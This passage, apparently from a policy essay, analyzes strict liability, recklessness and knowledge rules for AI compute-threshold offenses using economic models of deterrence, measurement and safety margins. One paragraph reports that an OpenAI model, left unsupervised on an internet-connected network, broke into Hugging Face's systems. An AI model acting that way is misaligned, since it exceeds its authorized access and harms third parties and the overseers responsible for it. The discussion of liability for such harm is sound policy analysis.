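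m is zero under strict liability, approaches 100% under a knowledge requirement, and lies somewhere in between under recklessness. Negligence fits this scale awkwardly and willfulness doesn't fit at all, because neither depends on how likely the developer thought a crossing was.

A developer whose q is below m risks nothing and goes ahead. Otherwise it expects to lose q × d × F, so it goes ahead only if b is larger than that, which means that q must be below b/(d × F). Together, these conditions say that the developer proceeds when:

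q < the larger of m and b/(d × F)

Here d is the developer's own estimate of the detection probability, which may be wrong.

The best cutoff for society differs from the developer's. Suppose a run that stays under the threshold is worth $50 million, all of which goes to the developer, and an unlicensed run that crosses it does $950 million of net harm. If q is the probability of crossing, the run's expected value to society is (1 − q) × $50 million − q × $950 million, which is positive only if q is below 5%. Parameswaran sets the recklessness standard at this cutoff, on the view that a risk is unjustified when its expected harm outweighs its expected benefit.

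The table shows the value of q at which each of three developers stops. Each would gain $50 million. The optimist puts d at 10%, the moderate at 50% and the pessimist at 100%.

| Rule | Penalty | Optimist stops at | Moderate stops at | Pessimist stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $2 billion | 25% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Strict liability | $10 billion | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Recklessness (m = 5%) | $2 billion | 25% | 5% | 5% |
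| Recklessness (m = 5%) | $10 billion | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Knowledge (m = 95%) | $10 billion | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Under strict liability, no single penalty is right for the optimist, the moderate and the pessimist. A $2 billion penalty is right for the moderate, because crossing the threshold does $1 billion of harm before subtracting the developer's gain, and a 50% chance of paying $2 billion is an expected penalty of $1 billion. At that level, though, the optimist accepts a 25% chance of crossing, and the pessimist gives up runs that society would want. Raising the penalty to $10 billion corrects the optimist's choice but makes the other two far too cautious.

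A recklessness rule protects anyone whose q is below 5%, however large the penalty, so a legislature can raise the penalty until even the optimist is deterred once q reaches 5%. Parameswaran proves that as the penalty grows, the share of people who make the wrong choice shrinks toward zero under recklessness. Under strict liability, that share cannot get arbitrarily close to zero. If all developers held the same belief about d, strict liability with the right penalty would do equally well, but their beliefs will probably differ because so little is known about d for an AI offense.

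Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law* (2003) draws a similar contrast for fines. When the fine exceeds the harm, strict liability discourages worthwhile acts, but a fault rule does not if courts apply it accurately. Parameswaran uses the same idea to reverse an older defense of mental-state requirements. In 1993 the legal scholar Jeffrey Parker took severe criminal penalties as given and argued that mental-state requirements were needed to shield people who didn't know they were doing harm. Parameswaran argues that severe penalties are acceptable because mental-state requirements already shield those people.

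The knowledge rule seems to deter poorly in this example. A developer that saw a 60% chance of crossing the threshold could go ahead without fear of conviction, at an expected cost to society of $550 million. A larger penalty would not help, because the developer would never have to pay it.

The amount of compute lost to excessive caution depends on the size of a laboratory's errors. Suppose the laboratory that plans for 95% of the threshold makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3% of the threshold. Its chance of crossing is then about 5%. To cut that chance to 0.5%, as the pessimist would under strict liability with a $10 billion penalty, it would have to plan for about 92% of the threshold, losing 3% of the compute that the law allows. If the standard deviation were 15%, the same reduction in the chance of crossing would lower the plan from 75% of the threshold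 to 61%.

Here, too much caution also costs society less than too little. Society loses $40 million in expected value when a developer drops a run with a 1% chance of crossing, and $150 million when one goes ahead with a run that has a 20% chance. A legislature committed to strict liability should therefore accept considerable over-deterrence. In this example, it would do much better with a penalty of $10 billion than with $2 billion unless nearly all developers had a very low q.

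### Where the result is fragile

Parameswaran assumes that a court learns exactly what the developer believed. Real courts would have to infer that belief, q, from the evidence. The 2021 draft has a section on courts that misread beliefs, but the section contains only the setup and the words "Analysis to follow".

Court errors could remove most of the recklessness rule's advantage over strict liability. Suppose the penalty is still $10 billion, but courts convict only half of the developers who recklessly crossed the threshold and wrongly convict a fifth of those who crossed it without being reckless. The optimist now accepts up to a 10% chance of crossing, the moderate still stops at 5%, and the pessimist stops at 2.5%. If developers' values of q are spread evenly between zero and 10%, the total loss from bad decisions is only about 14% smaller than under strict liability with the same penalty.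 With perfect courts, the recklessness rule would have eliminated that loss. This is a rough calculation that leaves out the cost of longer trials, and its error rates are invented, though not extreme.

Developers may also misjudge where a court would set m. Parameswaran shows that recklessness is then still roughly the right standard, but the right penalty is no longer the largest possible one, because that would frighten developers who think the law is stricter than it is.

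The 5% cutoff depends on the $950 million figure, which is also invented. If an unlicensed run over the threshold did $95 billion of net harm, the efficient cutoff would be about 0.05%. Almost anyone who planned a run near the threshold would be reckless by that standard, and the rule would work much like strict liability. People who believe frontier models could cause a catastrophe therefore have a reason to prefer a very low m, even if they accept the rest of the model.

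A training run 5% over a compute threshold is hardly more dangerous than one 5% under it. When a careful laboratory crosses the threshold by accident, society mainly loses the official review that should have happened first. If the net loss is only $50 million, the efficient cutoff rises to 50%. The model divides runs into harmless and harmful ones, which suits an offense like handling stolen goods better than a threshold on a continuous scale.

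The model also leaves out the license. A developer that fears strict liability may be able to apply for one instead of dropping a run. Suppose a license costs $5 million in fees and delay. The pessimist with a 1% chance of crossing would buy one and keep the $50 million run, so society would lose about $5 million plus the official's time, instead of $40 million. Over-deterrence should therefore be much less serious where licenses are cheap and quick to get, and worst where officials take a year to answer or refuse everyone.

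### Deliberate violators and the cost of proof

A deliberate violator has a q close to 100%, so it goes ahead when b exceeds d × F, whatever the value of m. The mental-state requirement affects that choice mainly by making liability harder to prove, which lowers d.

The invented probabilities in the discussion of detection put d at 65% under strict liability and 36% under a knowledge rule. With a $2 billion penalty, the expected sanctions are $1.3 billion and $720 million. Either is far more than enough to deter a violator that would gain $50 million, but only strict liability would deter one that would gain $1 billion. The legislature could make up the difference by raising the penalty under the knowledge rule to $3.6 billion, if the violator can pay it. Ease of proof therefore matters most when the violator has few assets or expects a very large gain.

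A recent economic model of distillation, another deliberate violation, suggests that penalties can work even when detection is uncertain. In distillation, a company trains a cheaper AI model on the outputs of a rival's model, often in breach of the rival's terms of service. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) assumes that the chance of detection rises with the amount of text the company collects, and that a company caught by a regulator pays a penalty and has to leave the market. The paper proves that some finite penalty stops distillation completely, whatever price the rival charges. The forced exit resembles the dissolution that companies could face under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

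A finite penalty may still be too large to pay. In a simplified version of Sen and colleagues' model, preventing all distillation of a rival's model requires a penalty of at least the revenue the rival would earn if every potential customer bought its model, divided by the chance of detecting a company that had copied a single token. If that revenue is $1 billion and the chance is one in a million, the penalty must be at least $1 quadrillion. Sen and colleagues find that a smaller penalty is enough to keep distillation below a chosen amount, which is more relevant to a licensing law that forbids only runs above a threshold. Their model has no mental-state test and does not cover honest mistakes, since a company that distills a rival's model knows what it is doing. They also find that full deterrence leaves customers worse off, because the rival can then charge monopoly prices.

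Posner's account of existing strict liability crimes shows when it makes sense to skip proof of a mental state. In many places, a robber who causes a death is liable for murder even if the death was nobody's fault. Someone who robs a federally insured bank commits a federal crime even if they don't know the bank is insured. In both cases prosecutors have less to prove, and because society places no value on robbery, it loses nothing if people stay further away from the offense. Training a model at 95% of the threshold, by contrast, is lawful and may be useful. The comparison with robbery is stronger if legislators regard large runs just below the threshold as nearly worthless or nearly as dangerous as those above it, though they should then consider lowering the threshold.

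Deffains and Fluet reach a stronger conclusion about fines. When a conviction carries no stigma, strict liability is better than a fault rule whenever judging fault costs anything. The apparent conflict with Parameswaran comes from the models' different assumptions. Deffains and Fluet assume that offenders know what harm they will do and agree about the chance of detection, d, which describes deliberate violators fairly well. Parameswaran assumes that offenders are unsure of the facts and disagree about d, which is much closer to the position of the near-threshold laboratory.

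Parameswaran also finds a case for strict liability when fines benefit society, for example by letting the government reduce taxes that distort the economy. Developers with a tiny chance of crossing the threshold go ahead under either rule, and a few of them cross by bad luck. A recklessness rule spares those few, so the government collects nothing from them. Strict liability can therefore be better if the revenue is valuable and the right penalty is small enough to be a fine. With prison, the argument reverses because each conviction is costly, and the best value of m rises above the 5% cutoff.

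Speeding fines are an example of a modest strict-liability penalty. Drivers pay whether or not they knew their speed, but Posner regards the small fine as a price for creating danger rather than a real criminal punishment. A legislature could impose a similar fine on developers who accidentally cross a compute threshold.

### Stigma

A convicted developer can also lose customers, employees and investors. Deffains and Fluet model a population of good citizens, who avoid doing unjustified harm anyway, and others who only want to be thought good. Under strict liability, courts sometimes convict good citizens, so people learn little about an offender's character from a conviction. Under a fault rule, they learn that the offender did something unjustified. The shame is therefore usually greater under a fault rule, which can deter more people with the same fine and the same chance of detection.

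Deffains and Fluet find that when fines alone would deter too little, a fault rule always deters more than strict liability if good citizens are a majority or if most harmful acts go undetected. Strict liability can deter more when convictions are common, because a clean record then distinguishes those who have one. There are few frontier developers, and they would probably be prosecuted rarely, which suggests that a fault rule would deter them more.

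The effect of stigma would have to be large to make up for harder proof. In the earlier example of a deliberate violator facing a $2 billion penalty, d is 65% under strict liability and 36% under a knowledge rule. If a strict liability conviction carries no stigma, a knowledge conviction would have to cost the company another $1.6 billion in lost reputation to deter equally well. A large developer might lose that much if its customers left, but a shell company has no reputation to lose.

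Stigma also depends on what people already think is wrong. Deffains and Fluet conclude that when an act breaks only a weak social norm, strict liability works about as well as a fault rule and costs less. Few people have moral feelings about whether a training run uses 10^26 operations. They might feel strongly about a company that hid a dangerous project from the government, but much less so about one that miscounted its operations.

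Posner doubts that corporate convictions carry much stigma, because a company acts through individuals who come and go. He also thinks companies are less likely than individuals to become too careful, since they are less averse to risk and can only be fined. Both points make strict liability easier to justify for a company than for its executives, who could go to prison.

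## Economic models of the choice to measure compute

So far q, the developer's estimate of its chance of crossing the threshold, has been fixed. In practice a developer can pay engineers to find out more. Take the moderate developer, who puts the chance of detection at 50% and would gain $50 million from a run. Suppose that for $1 million, a price within the range guessed earlier for careful accounting, it can learn for certain whether the run would cross the threshold before committing to it. The developer can then train without measuring, measure and train only if the run would be lawful, or drop the run.

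### What ignorance is worth

Let q be 20% and the penalty $2 billion. Under strict liability, training without measuring has an expected return of minus $150 million, which is the run's $50 million value less an expected penalty of $200 million. Dropping the run returns nothing. The developer therefore measures, for an expected return of $39 million, which is an 80% chance of a lawful run worth $50 million, less the $1 million fee.

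Under a knowledge rule, the same developer does better by not measuring its compute. With a 20% chance of crossing the threshold, it is far from practically certain that it will cross, so if courts have no willful-blindness doctrine, it can train without measuring and keep the full $50 million. Measuring still returns only $39 million, because a developer that learned it was going to cross would have to drop the run or become a knowing offender. Not measuring therefore gains the developer $11 million but costs society $189 million, since the expected social value is minus $150 million for the unmeasured run and $39 million for the measured one.

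Hamdani (2007), in *Mens Rea and the Cost of Ignorance*, based a defense of strict liability on this problem. Strict liability is usually explained as sparing prosecutors from having to prove what the accused was thinking. Hamdani argues that it can also make genuinely ignorant people find out the facts, whereas a mental-state requirement assures them that they can go ahead without punishment. That assurance does less damage when people have other reasons to learn the facts. A heroin dealer has to know what is in the bag because the price depends on it. A shop earns the same on a bottle of whisky whether the customer is 17 or 22, so the shopkeeper has no commercial reason to ask. Hamdani analyzes liquor sales to minors, along with regulatory offenses and the criminal liability of corporate officers. The essay predicts that strict liability will be especially useful for elements of a crime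 where people lose almost nothing by being ignorant.

The cost to a laboratory of not knowing its compute depends on how precise a figure it needs. In the example, not knowing is worth $11 million to the laboratory, or 5.5% of its $200 million chip bill, and it could easily waste more than that by running its cluster without tracking usage. Any laboratory will therefore track its chip-hours and tokens regardless of the legal rule, and will know whether its total is nearer 5 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^26.

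A developer has no commercial reason to know whether its total compute is 9.9 × 10^25 or 1.01 × 10^26. Different teams hold the figures for the main run, the discarded reinforcement-learning attempts and the rejected synthetic data, and each team can do its work without anyone adding them up. The executive who approves the budget needs to know even less. A near-threshold developer therefore loses almost nothing by not knowing the legal total, and by Hamdani's test, strict liability is most useful in this situation.

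The argument also requires that the company can find out how much compute was used. If a model's original developer published nothing about its compute, strict liability would only discourage another company from using the model, not lead that company to measure the compute.

A laboratory also gains less from not measuring its compute if it can easily adjust a run that would cross the threshold. Suppose it can shorten such a run at a loss of $2 million instead of abandoning it. Measuring then returns $48.6 million, and the advantage of not measuring under the knowledge rule falls from $11 million to $1.4 million. An investor or cloud company that insisted on seeing a compute count might then be enough to persuade the laboratory to measure.

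### When strict liability leads to too much measuring

In theory, strict liability leads people to acquire information when society would want them to and then take the right precautions. This main theoretical result comes from Shavell (1992), *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, and *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarizes it. The result suggests that strict liability would not make developers measure compute too much.

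Measuring compute is a form of care, so the economic reasoning about care in accident law applies to it. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell 2002) gives an example in which an accident would cause a loss of 100. With no care, the expected loss is 15. Moderate care costs 3 and reduces the expected loss to 10, for a total of 13. High care costs 6 and reduces it to 8, for a total of 14. Someone who has to pay for all the harm faces the same totals as society does, and so chooses moderate care, which has the lowest total.

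This works only if the expected penalty equals the harm, as it does for the moderate developer facing a $2 billion penalty. Measuring at a q of 20% was therefore worth $39 million both to the developer and to society.

*Accommodating Legal Ignorance*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review about people who do not know the law, gives the algebra for other cases. In the notation used here, with C as the cost of measuring, the developer measures only if C is smaller than both of these amounts:

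(1 − q) × b  and  q × (d × F − b)

A developer that would otherwise drop the run compares the cost of measuring, C, with its expected gain from a lawful run, (1 − q) × b. A developer that would otherwise train without measuring compares C with the expected loss it avoids by not crossing the threshold, q × (d × F − b). For society, the second comparison uses the net harm of $950 million instead of d × F − b. If the expected penalty, d × F, is larger than the harm, a developer will pay for measurements that society would not want.

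In the article's example, an act is worth $1,000 to the person doing it and causes $500 of harm to someone else. The person thinks there is a 50% chance that the act is unlawful, in which case the liability is $1,500. A definite answer from a lawyer would be worth up to $250 to the person, but society would gain nothing from it, because the act does more good than harm either way.

Jeffrey Parker made the same criticism of strict liability in 1993, before Hamdani's essay. According to Parameswaran, Parker argued that fear of punishment makes people acquire information even when it costs more than it is worth. Suppose the penalty is $10 billion, a perfect measurement costs $40 million, and q is 2%. Training without measuring would be best for society, with an expected value of $30 million. The developer won't do that, because its expected penalty would be $100 million. It measures instead,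 which has an expected value of $9 million for both the developer and society. The measurement costs $40 million and prevents an expected net harm of $19 million.

Hamdani relied on Shavell's 1992 result to claim that strict liability produces the right amount of information. Parameswaran shows that this holds only for people whose estimate of d happens to make the expected penalty right. The table applies the two conditions above to the optimist, the moderate and the pessimist under strict liability with a $2 billion penalty.

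| Developer's estimate of d | Pays $1 million to measure if q is between | Pays $40 million to measure if q is between |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (optimist) | 0.7% and 98% | Never |
| 50% (moderate, and best for society) | 0.1% and 98% | 4.2% and 20% |
| 100% (pessimist) | 0.05% and 98% | 2.1% and 20% |

When measuring costs $1 million, almost any developer with a real doubt does it, and the disagreement about d hardly matters. A developer that put d below 2.5% would not pay even that, because it would train regardless of the result. At $40 million, the optimist never measures and the pessimist measures too readily.

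Parker's objection therefore depends on how much measuring costs. Forty million dollars is ten times the earlier guess for a heavy accounting effort, and about the cost of leaving the 16,000-chip cluster idle for five weeks. Counting the operations in a run of 10^26 FLOP would probably not cost that much. But a smaller developer could face a similar choice. If a run of 10^25 FLOP would earn $5 million and careful accounting cost $4 million, the proportions would be the same as in Parker's case, assuming the harm and the penalty were also a tenth as large. A low threshold therefore makes wasteful measuring more likely.

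Insurance complicates Shavell's result. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that when people can insure against liability, they may be better off not knowing how risky their activity is. Someone who learns that an activity is dangerous faces the full cost of that danger, while someone who stays uninformed can insure at a price based on the average risk. A developer that could insure against civil penalties might prefer not to measure its compute for the same reason. Bajtelsmit and Thistle exclude nonmonetary sanctions from their analysis because nobody can insure against them, so the threat of prison would not discourage measurement in this way.

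### Developers just below a recklessness standard

A recklessness rule avoids much of the waste that worried Parker, but it gives some developers no reason to measure. Suppose the standard is 5%, measurement again costs $1 million, and q is 4%. The developer can train without measuring and keep $50 million, because no court could convict it. If it measured, it would expect to make $47 million. The unmeasured run is worth $10 million to society and the measured run $47 million, so measuring would benefit society by $37 million but cost the developer $3 million.

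Parameswaran shows that this incentive is one-sided. A developer whose belief is slightly above the standard wants to measure, because a reassuring result would bring its belief below the standard and protect it from conviction, while a developer slightly below is already safe and has nothing to gain. Society would benefit if both measured, since information is most useful when the decision is close. Without a willful-blindness doctrine, the best standard is therefore lower than 5%, so that some developers on each side of 5% measure.

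How much lower depends on the accuracy of the measurement. Suppose it costs almost nothing and gives the right answer 90% of the time. A developer that initially put its chance of crossing at 0.6% would raise that estimate to about 5% after a bad result. If it started below 0.6%, no result could change what society would want it to do. Parameswaran proves that the best standard lies between 0.6% and 5%, which puts it between strict liability and recklessness. As the measurement becomes perfect, the best standard falls to zero, which is strict liability. This supports Hamdani for compute in particular, because a developer with good logs can count its operations accurately and cheaply.

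The lower standard works only if the government enforces it. Once a developer has decided whether to measure its compute, 5% is again the best standard for judging what it did next. A developer that expected prosecutors or judges to be lenient and apply 5% would plan for that standard, and the lower figure in the statute would not lead it to measure.

Some developers would also measure only to protect themselves. A developer that puts d at 0.4% and faces a penalty of $10 billion would train even if it were sure of crossing, because the expected penalty of $40 million is less than its gain. If q is 20% and the measurement is right 90% of the time, there is a 2% chance that the run crosses and the measurement wrongly clears it, which would protect the developer from conviction. The developer would therefore pay up to $800,000, or 2% of $40 million, for an audit that could not change its plans.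 Parameswaran finds that a higher penalty reduces this waste, because fewer developers would then train whatever the measurement showed.

### Willful blindness as a duty to measure

Courts can remove the incentive to stay ignorant by punishing ignorance. In Parameswaran's version of the willful-blindness doctrine, a developer that measures is judged by what it believed afterward, and one that chose not to measure is treated as if it had measured and gotten a bad result. Suppose the measurement is right 90% of the time. If a developer starts with a 4% chance of crossing the threshold, a bad result would have raised its estimate to 27%. That is above the 5% standard, so a developer that skipped the measurement is guilty if the run does cross. If it starts at 0.5%, a bad result would have raised its estimate to only 4.3%, so it can skip the measurement safely.

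With this doctrine, the best standard for developers that measure goes back to 5%, and a very large penalty is again best. Parameswaran proves that a recklessness rule with a large enough penalty then leads nearly everyone to choose correctly whether to measure and whether to train.

American courts apply a much narrower doctrine of willful blindness. In *Global-Tech*, the Supreme Court required that the accused believe the fact is highly probable. A laboratory that saw a 4% or even a 20% chance of crossing the threshold would not meet that requirement, so the doctrine would not make it measure its compute. A legislature would have to write a duty to measure into the statute. It could, for example, require any developer that plans a run above 80% of the threshold to keep a running count of its compute, and treat failure to do so as recklessness.

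A written duty of this kind would also make the court's job easier, because it is much simpler to prove whether a developer kept the required count than what it believed. In the model, the court knows what the developer believed before deciding not to measure, and how accurate the measurement would have been. But a developer that never wrote down its chance of crossing could plausibly claim 0.5% when the truth was 4%.

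Parameswaran thinks it may be appropriate to treat a willfully blind person as having actual knowledge when the person had a clear opportunity to get credible information. That condition would cover a laboratory that ignored its own logs, but not one that had only a rough forecast.

### Paying to learn what the law counts

A developer may be sure of its compute measurements but unsure of the law. In 1990 the legal scholar Louis Kaplow modeled people who can pay to learn whether an act is subject to sanctions. Parameswaran notes that Kaplow's model assumes the answer is costly but always correct. The running example makes the same assumption about its $1 million measurement.

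Parameswaran gives a related explanation of why ignorance of the law is no excuse. Courts can strike down a law that is too vague for an ordinary person to understand, so anyone who looks up a valid law should get a reliable answer. When information is that accurate, the best rule is close to strict liability. Facts can be harder to establish. For example, a shopkeeper who doubts a customer's age can only check an identity document, which may be fake.

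For training compute, the comparison may go the other way. A laboratory could use its logs to count operations to within perhaps 1%, but the FRONTIER Act doesn't make clear whether the compute used to generate synthetic data counts. A lawyer might only be able to say "probably not". *Accommodating Legal Ignorance* points out that clients can't tell how useful advice will be until they have paid for it, and that they probably underestimate how often the law has no clear answer. They therefore buy too much advice. A clear counting rule would save developers that expense and strengthen the case for holding them strictly liable under it.

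Kaplow and Shavell (1992), in *Private versus Socially Optimal Provision of Ex Ante Legal Advice*, examined how much people spend on legal advice before they act. When the advice is about what the law, correctly applied, would require, people buy the right amount under strict liability and too much under negligence. Bajtelsmit and Thistle explain that this happens because anyone who meets the negligence standard escapes all liability, even for harm that still occurs.

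Kaplow and Shavell find that, under either rule, people buy too much advice about mistakes the legal system will make. For example, a laboratory might pay a consultant to learn that the regulator estimates compute with the short design formula, which gave a figure about 7% too low for the largest Llama 3.1 model. The laboratory could then train slightly past the threshold with less fear of discovery, but society would gain nothing from the advice.

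### Facts that a developer learns too late

Under strict liability, a laboratory that keeps a running count can stop at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, before it crosses the threshold. A laboratory that audits after the run can learn only whether it has already committed a crime. If the run did cross the threshold and the audit report would raise the chance of conviction by ten percentage points, a $2 billion penalty means the report would add $200 million to the laboratory's expected penalty. Strict liability therefore encourages counting during the run but may discourage checking the count afterward, when it could be most accurate. A legislature that wanted final audits would have to require them separately.

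The same problem is much worse for an offense that depends on a model's abilities, such as the precursor traits in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Before training, a developer can calculate compute from its plans, but it can only predict the model's abilities from smaller models, and those predictions may be poor.

The table uses Parameswaran's model to show the range of q in which a forecast could change what society would want the developer to do. It keeps the 5% cutoff from the running example and assumes that the forecast costs almost nothing.

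| Chance that the forecast is right | Worth having if q is between |
|---|---|
| 60% | 3.4% and 7.3% |
| 90% | 0.6% and 32% |
| 99% | 0.05% and 84% |

A forecast that is right 60% of the time is useful to very few developers. Strict liability would mainly make the others drop runs, since they'd have no other way to lower their risk. It would not produce better forecasts. The best standard without a willful-blindness doctrine would then lie between 3.4% and 5%, close to ordinary recklessness. Hamdani's case for strict liability is therefore much stronger for a compute threshold than for a list of traits.

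A developer can learn far more about a model by testing it once it exists. But if training the model was already a crime, testing can't undo the crime, and a positive result would give prosecutors evidence. Under a knowledge rule, the developer might avoid conviction by never testing. A law could reduce this problem by making it an offense to skip the tests or to keep using a model after it fails them, and by not punishing developers for traits they could not have foreseen.

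### Incriminating evidence and the case for no-fault liability

The argument that fault rules discourage companies from looking for risks also appears in debates about harm caused by AI systems. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposed that anyone who deploys a model should be liable for what it does, under both criminal and civil law, however careful they were. The post was written after an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One commenter argued that a negligence rule could discourage companies from producing evidence of their models' risks, because a company that had such evidence and deployed anyway would look negligent. No-fault liability removes that reason to avoid the evidence. The commenter thought this especially important in a field with no settled standard of careful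 behavior.

Other commenters objected to the proposal. One accepted that if a dog bites someone, its owner should pay the medical bills, but called it "deranged" to treat the owner as having bitten the victim. Another asked what criminal liability would add, since companies mostly pay fines in either case and only individuals can go to prison. A third predicted that liability would lead to defensive caution, as it has in other fields, which would be a large loss if AI does a great deal of good. A fourth thought that strict criminal liability would practically require shutting down the most advanced models. The post's author replied that courts would fine companies occasionally and close only the most irresponsible ones.

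The prediction of a shutdown applies poorly to a compute threshold. No developer can guarantee that a model will never do anything illegal, but it can keep a run well below 10^26 operations or apply for a license, if licenses are available. The question about criminal liability is more relevant here. In the examples above, developers measure compute because the expected penalty is large, and a civil fine of $2 billion would have the same effect on a company that could pay it.

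Some commenters also argued that existing negligence law was enough. One pointed out that OpenAI already knew its models could find unknown security holes, yet let one work unsupervised for more than an hour on an internet-connected network. The commenter compared this to leaving hundreds of earthmoving machines running behind a chicken-wire fence.

Whether a negligence rule rewards ignorance depends on how the legislature writes it. Shavell's 1992 article considered some versions in which liability depends only on the precautions a person took, and others in which it also depends on whether the person tried to become informed. A laboratory that copied its compute total from a planning spreadsheet might escape conviction if the court asked only whether its safety margin was reasonable given what it knew. If the court also asked whether a reasonable laboratory would have spent $1 million on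 a proper count, the laboratory could not use its lack of records as a defense.

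## Economic models of risk-averse firms near the threshold

Every compute estimate has some error, so a developer that plans a training run at exactly the threshold of 10^26 FLOP has an even chance of going over. A developer that means to obey the law will therefore keep a safety margin between its planned compute and the threshold. Economists have studied a very similar problem, in which a business doesn't know exactly where the legal limit is.

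### Why a small step back can be worth so much

*Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission, uses the example of a railroad whose engines throw sparks onto farmers' fields. The railroad can save money by running more trains or buying fewer spark arresters. It pays for the fires only if a court finds that it went too far, and it can't be sure in advance what the court will decide.

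This uncertainty pulls the railroad in two directions. It may escape liability, which tempts it to take too little care. But every extra bit of care also lowers the chance that it will have to pay anything at all, which tempts it to take too much. Let x be the railroad's level of activity, L(x) the expected harm, F(x) the chance of liability, and x* the level that is best for society. A prime marks the rate at which a quantity changes with x. The railroad holds back too much when:

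F′(x*) × L(x*) > [1 − F(x*)] × L′(x*)

Suppose that at the best number of trains, the expected harm is $1 million and the chance of liability is 50%. One more train a day would add $50,000 of harm, and the railroad expects to avoid paying for half of that, or $25,000. If the extra train also raises the chance of liability by ten percentage points, that increase adds $100,000 to what the railroad expects to pay. This is more than the $25,000 it avoids, so the railroad runs too few trains. If the chance rises by only one point, the increase adds $10,000, which is less than $25,000, so the railroad runs too many.

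Calfee and Craswell show that a business may be too cautious, or not cautious enough, even when the court is equally likely to be too strict or too lenient. Posner had suggested that mistakes about the legal standard change behavior only when they are biased.

Under a licensing law, the developer knows the threshold but is unsure of its own total. Which of the two is uncertain makes little difference, because the chance of liability still rises as the developer's plan approaches the threshold. The form of the penalty matters more. A railroad that causes less harm pays less if a court finds it liable, but a fixed penalty for crossing a threshold is the same for a run 1% over as for one 50% over, so the only benefit of staying further below the threshold is a lower chance of crossing it.

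### The safety margin in numbers

Suppose that liability is strict and that crossing 10^26 FLOP carries an expected sanction of $1 billion, for example a $2 billion penalty with a 50% chance of conviction. The developer's errors are normally distributed, with a standard error that is a fixed share of the planned total. The table gives the chance of crossing and the expected sanction.

| Planned run, as a share of the threshold | 10% standard error | 3% standard error | 1% standard error |
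|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 38% ($379 million) | 15% ($151 million) | 0.1% ($1 million) |
| 95% | 30% ($299 million) | 4% ($40 million) | Almost none |
| 90% | 13% ($133 million) | 0.01% ($0.1 million) | Almost none |
| 80% | 0.6% ($6 million) | Almost none | Almost none |

Moving the plan from 90% to 80% of the threshold saves the developer $127 million if the error is 10%. If the error is 3%, the move saves only about $0.1 million and would hardly be worth making.

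The best plan also depends on the value of the compute the developer gives up. If a run at the full threshold is worth $50 million and a smaller run is worth proportionally less, each percentage point below the threshold costs $500,000. The best plan is then about 76% of the threshold with a 10% error, 91% with a 3% error, and 96% or 97% with a 1% error. Lost compute and expected sanctions together cost about $13 million, $5 million and $2 million in these three cases. Cutting the error from 10% to 3% therefore saves about $8 million, twice the earlier guess for a heavy accounting effort, so strict liability gives the developer a reason to measure better as well as to plan smaller runs.

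Whether these margins are too wide depends on the harm. If an accidental crossing does $1 billion of harm, the margins are right. If it does only $50 million, the best plan for society would be about 85% of the threshold with a 10% error and 93% with a 3% error. The developer's extra caution would then cost society roughly $3 million and $1 million respectively, which is small for a run of this size. The loss would be much larger if the project had to be a certain size to be useful, because the developer would then drop it instead of shrinking it.

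A developer that keeps a running count and can stop at 98% of the threshold needs a margin only for errors in the count, so it can tolerate larger errors in its forecast. But developers usually set the schedule of a training run in advance and gain a good deal from its final stretch, so they lose some of that benefit if they stop early.

Legal uncertainty can widen the margin more than measurement error does. Suppose the developer can measure its total to within 3%, but sees a 1% chance that a court will include synthetic data that would raise that total by 25%. If it still plans for 91% of the threshold, that chance adds $10 million to its expected sanctions. Its best plan is now about 76% of the threshold, the same as if it had no such legal doubt but could measure only to within 10%.

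Even a risk-neutral firm will therefore give up something for a clearer rule. Baker and Raskolnikov (2017), in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, find that legal or factual uncertainty harms such firms when larger violations are more likely to attract enforcement. A firm can reduce this harm only slightly by adjusting its behavior. They use this to explain why well-advised corporations lobby for clear rules and accept less favorable ones in exchange. In the example, a developer would be better off under a new rule that cut its error from 10% to 3%, even if the rule also lowered the threshold by 15%.

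### Other penalties and low odds of punishment

Calfee and Craswell suggest two ways to reduce excessive caution, one of which is for the legislature to raise the threshold. In most cases businesses would respond by planning larger training runs, but not proportionally larger, so raising the threshold by 10% would increase the size of planned runs by somewhat less than 10%.

It could also make the penalty start near zero and grow with the size of the violation. Calfee and Craswell prove that a firm never holds back too much if it pays only for the extra harm done beyond the threshold. It may hold back too little because it may escape punishment, but dividing the penalty by the probability of liability corrects that. If the expected sanction were $10 million for each percentage point over the threshold, a run planned at 90% of the threshold with a 10% error would carry an expected sanction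 of $6 million, compared with $133 million under the fixed penalty. A developer that trained at double the threshold would still face $1 billion.

Prison is harder to scale to the size of an overrun. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) point out in *Public Enforcement of Law* that the early part of a sentence may be the worst, because of brutal treatment or the stigma of having been in prison at all. Even a one-month sentence for a tiny overrun would make the penalty rise sharply at the threshold.

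When the chance of punishment is low, a fixed penalty can completely fail to deter. If the chance of conviction in the example is 1%, the expected sanction for crossing the threshold is $20 million. A developer with a 3% error that wanted to stay legal would plan for about 95% of the threshold. But any run planned at more than about a third over the threshold would be more profitable, and because the penalty is fixed, an even larger run would be more profitable still.

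### What a knowledge rule changes

Under a knowledge rule, an honest mistake carries no penalty, so the developer has no legal reason to keep a margin below the threshold. The table shows the largest profitable plan under three rules. As in the earlier example, it treats a 5% chance of crossing the threshold as recklessness and a 95% chance as knowledge. It also assumes that courts make no mistakes.

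| Standard error | Strict liability | Recklessness | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% of the threshold | 86% | 120% |
| 3% | 91% | 95% | 105% |
| 1% | 96–97% | 98% | 102% |

More accurate measurement lets a developer train a larger model under strict liability or recklessness, but it forces the developer to train a smaller one under a knowledge rule, because the developer becomes certain at a smaller planned size that it will cross the threshold. In practice, a jury would be unlikely to acquit a company whose plan called for 120% of the threshold, so the limit is probably a plan just under 100%, which would still result in crossing nearly half the time.

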